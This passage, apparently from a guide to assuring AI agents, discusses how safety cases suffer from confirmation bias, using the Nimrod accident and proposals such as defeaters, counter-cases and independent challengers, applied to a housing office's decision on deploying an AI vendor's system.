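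These figures count only public disclosures, so they don't show how many developers skipped the tests. A developer may have unpublished results that it would show a serious customer under a confidentiality agreement. The housing office should ask for any such results before signing the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

The Index also found that nearly all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Two vendors' test reports might therefore describe the same underlying model, and would then add less confidence than two independent results.

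### Authors who look for support

People who set out to show that a system is safe may gather favourable evidence and stop looking for faults. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that people tend to notice and trust evidence that confirms what they already believe, so analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe.

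In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. In the 2009 Nimrod Review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers that had been in the design for decades. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They had also left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had not done its job properly.

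Feakins and colleagues call a case that rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety", and worry that AI developers could produce such cases by writing the argument only when a model is ready for release. Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout the system's life. A housing office would therefore start its case before choosing a vendor, when a bad result could still change the choice.

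Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. A new name probably wouldn't have been enough, since people who believed the aircraft was safe could have written a complacent risk case.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree with much of the criticism, and call complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. Their remedy is to record doubts in the case as "defeaters", which can challenge any claim, argument or piece of evidence. Before the case is finished, its authors must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the case so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how it was answered.

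One defeater for the housing office's first claim would be "both officers overlook the same kinds of fact". The upper end of the interval for omissions is 1.7%, so the result stays within the 2% limit only if the officers catch at least about 85% of real omissions. The office could ask somebody else to plant 40 omissions among the files. If the officers caught 37, the corrected upper end would be about 1.8%, and the claim would survive. If they caught 30, it would be about 2.3%, and the office would have to withdraw the claim or test again. (The catch rate is itself an estimate, so a result near 85% would settle little.)

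Bloomfield and Rushby also see a use for counter-cases, which argue against the claim. The housing office's board could ask someone outside the project to write the best case against launch. That person might point out that the advice may be unfair to applicants born abroad, that officers catch only a quarter of wrong advice, and that nobody has tested the vendor's machines. The office's own results already include all of this, but it reads very differently as one argument than in separate rows beside good news.

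Challengers have to be free to report what they find. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes that they report directly to a board committee and have no financial interest in the project. Managers could correct factual errors but not soften the findings. The Nimrod case shows that such rules are not enough by themselves, because an independent adviser must also examine the evidence.

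Janssen would grade the evidence behind each assumption as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. The vendor's promise not to change the model without notice would be "asserted" until the office had evidence to support it. The security of the vendor's machines would be "unknown", which Janssen treats as a finding. These grades make doubts harder to hide, but they are not probabilities. Janssen acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the method. One suggested test is to give boards the same proposal with and without the challengers' findings and compare their decisions.

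Authors can also defeat the purpose of recording doubts by choosing weak ones and refuting them. A reviewer can check for this by looking at whether any doubt has changed the case. If the authors have refuted fifty doubts without narrowing a claim, repeating a test or delaying a launch, they were probably still looking for evidence to support their case.
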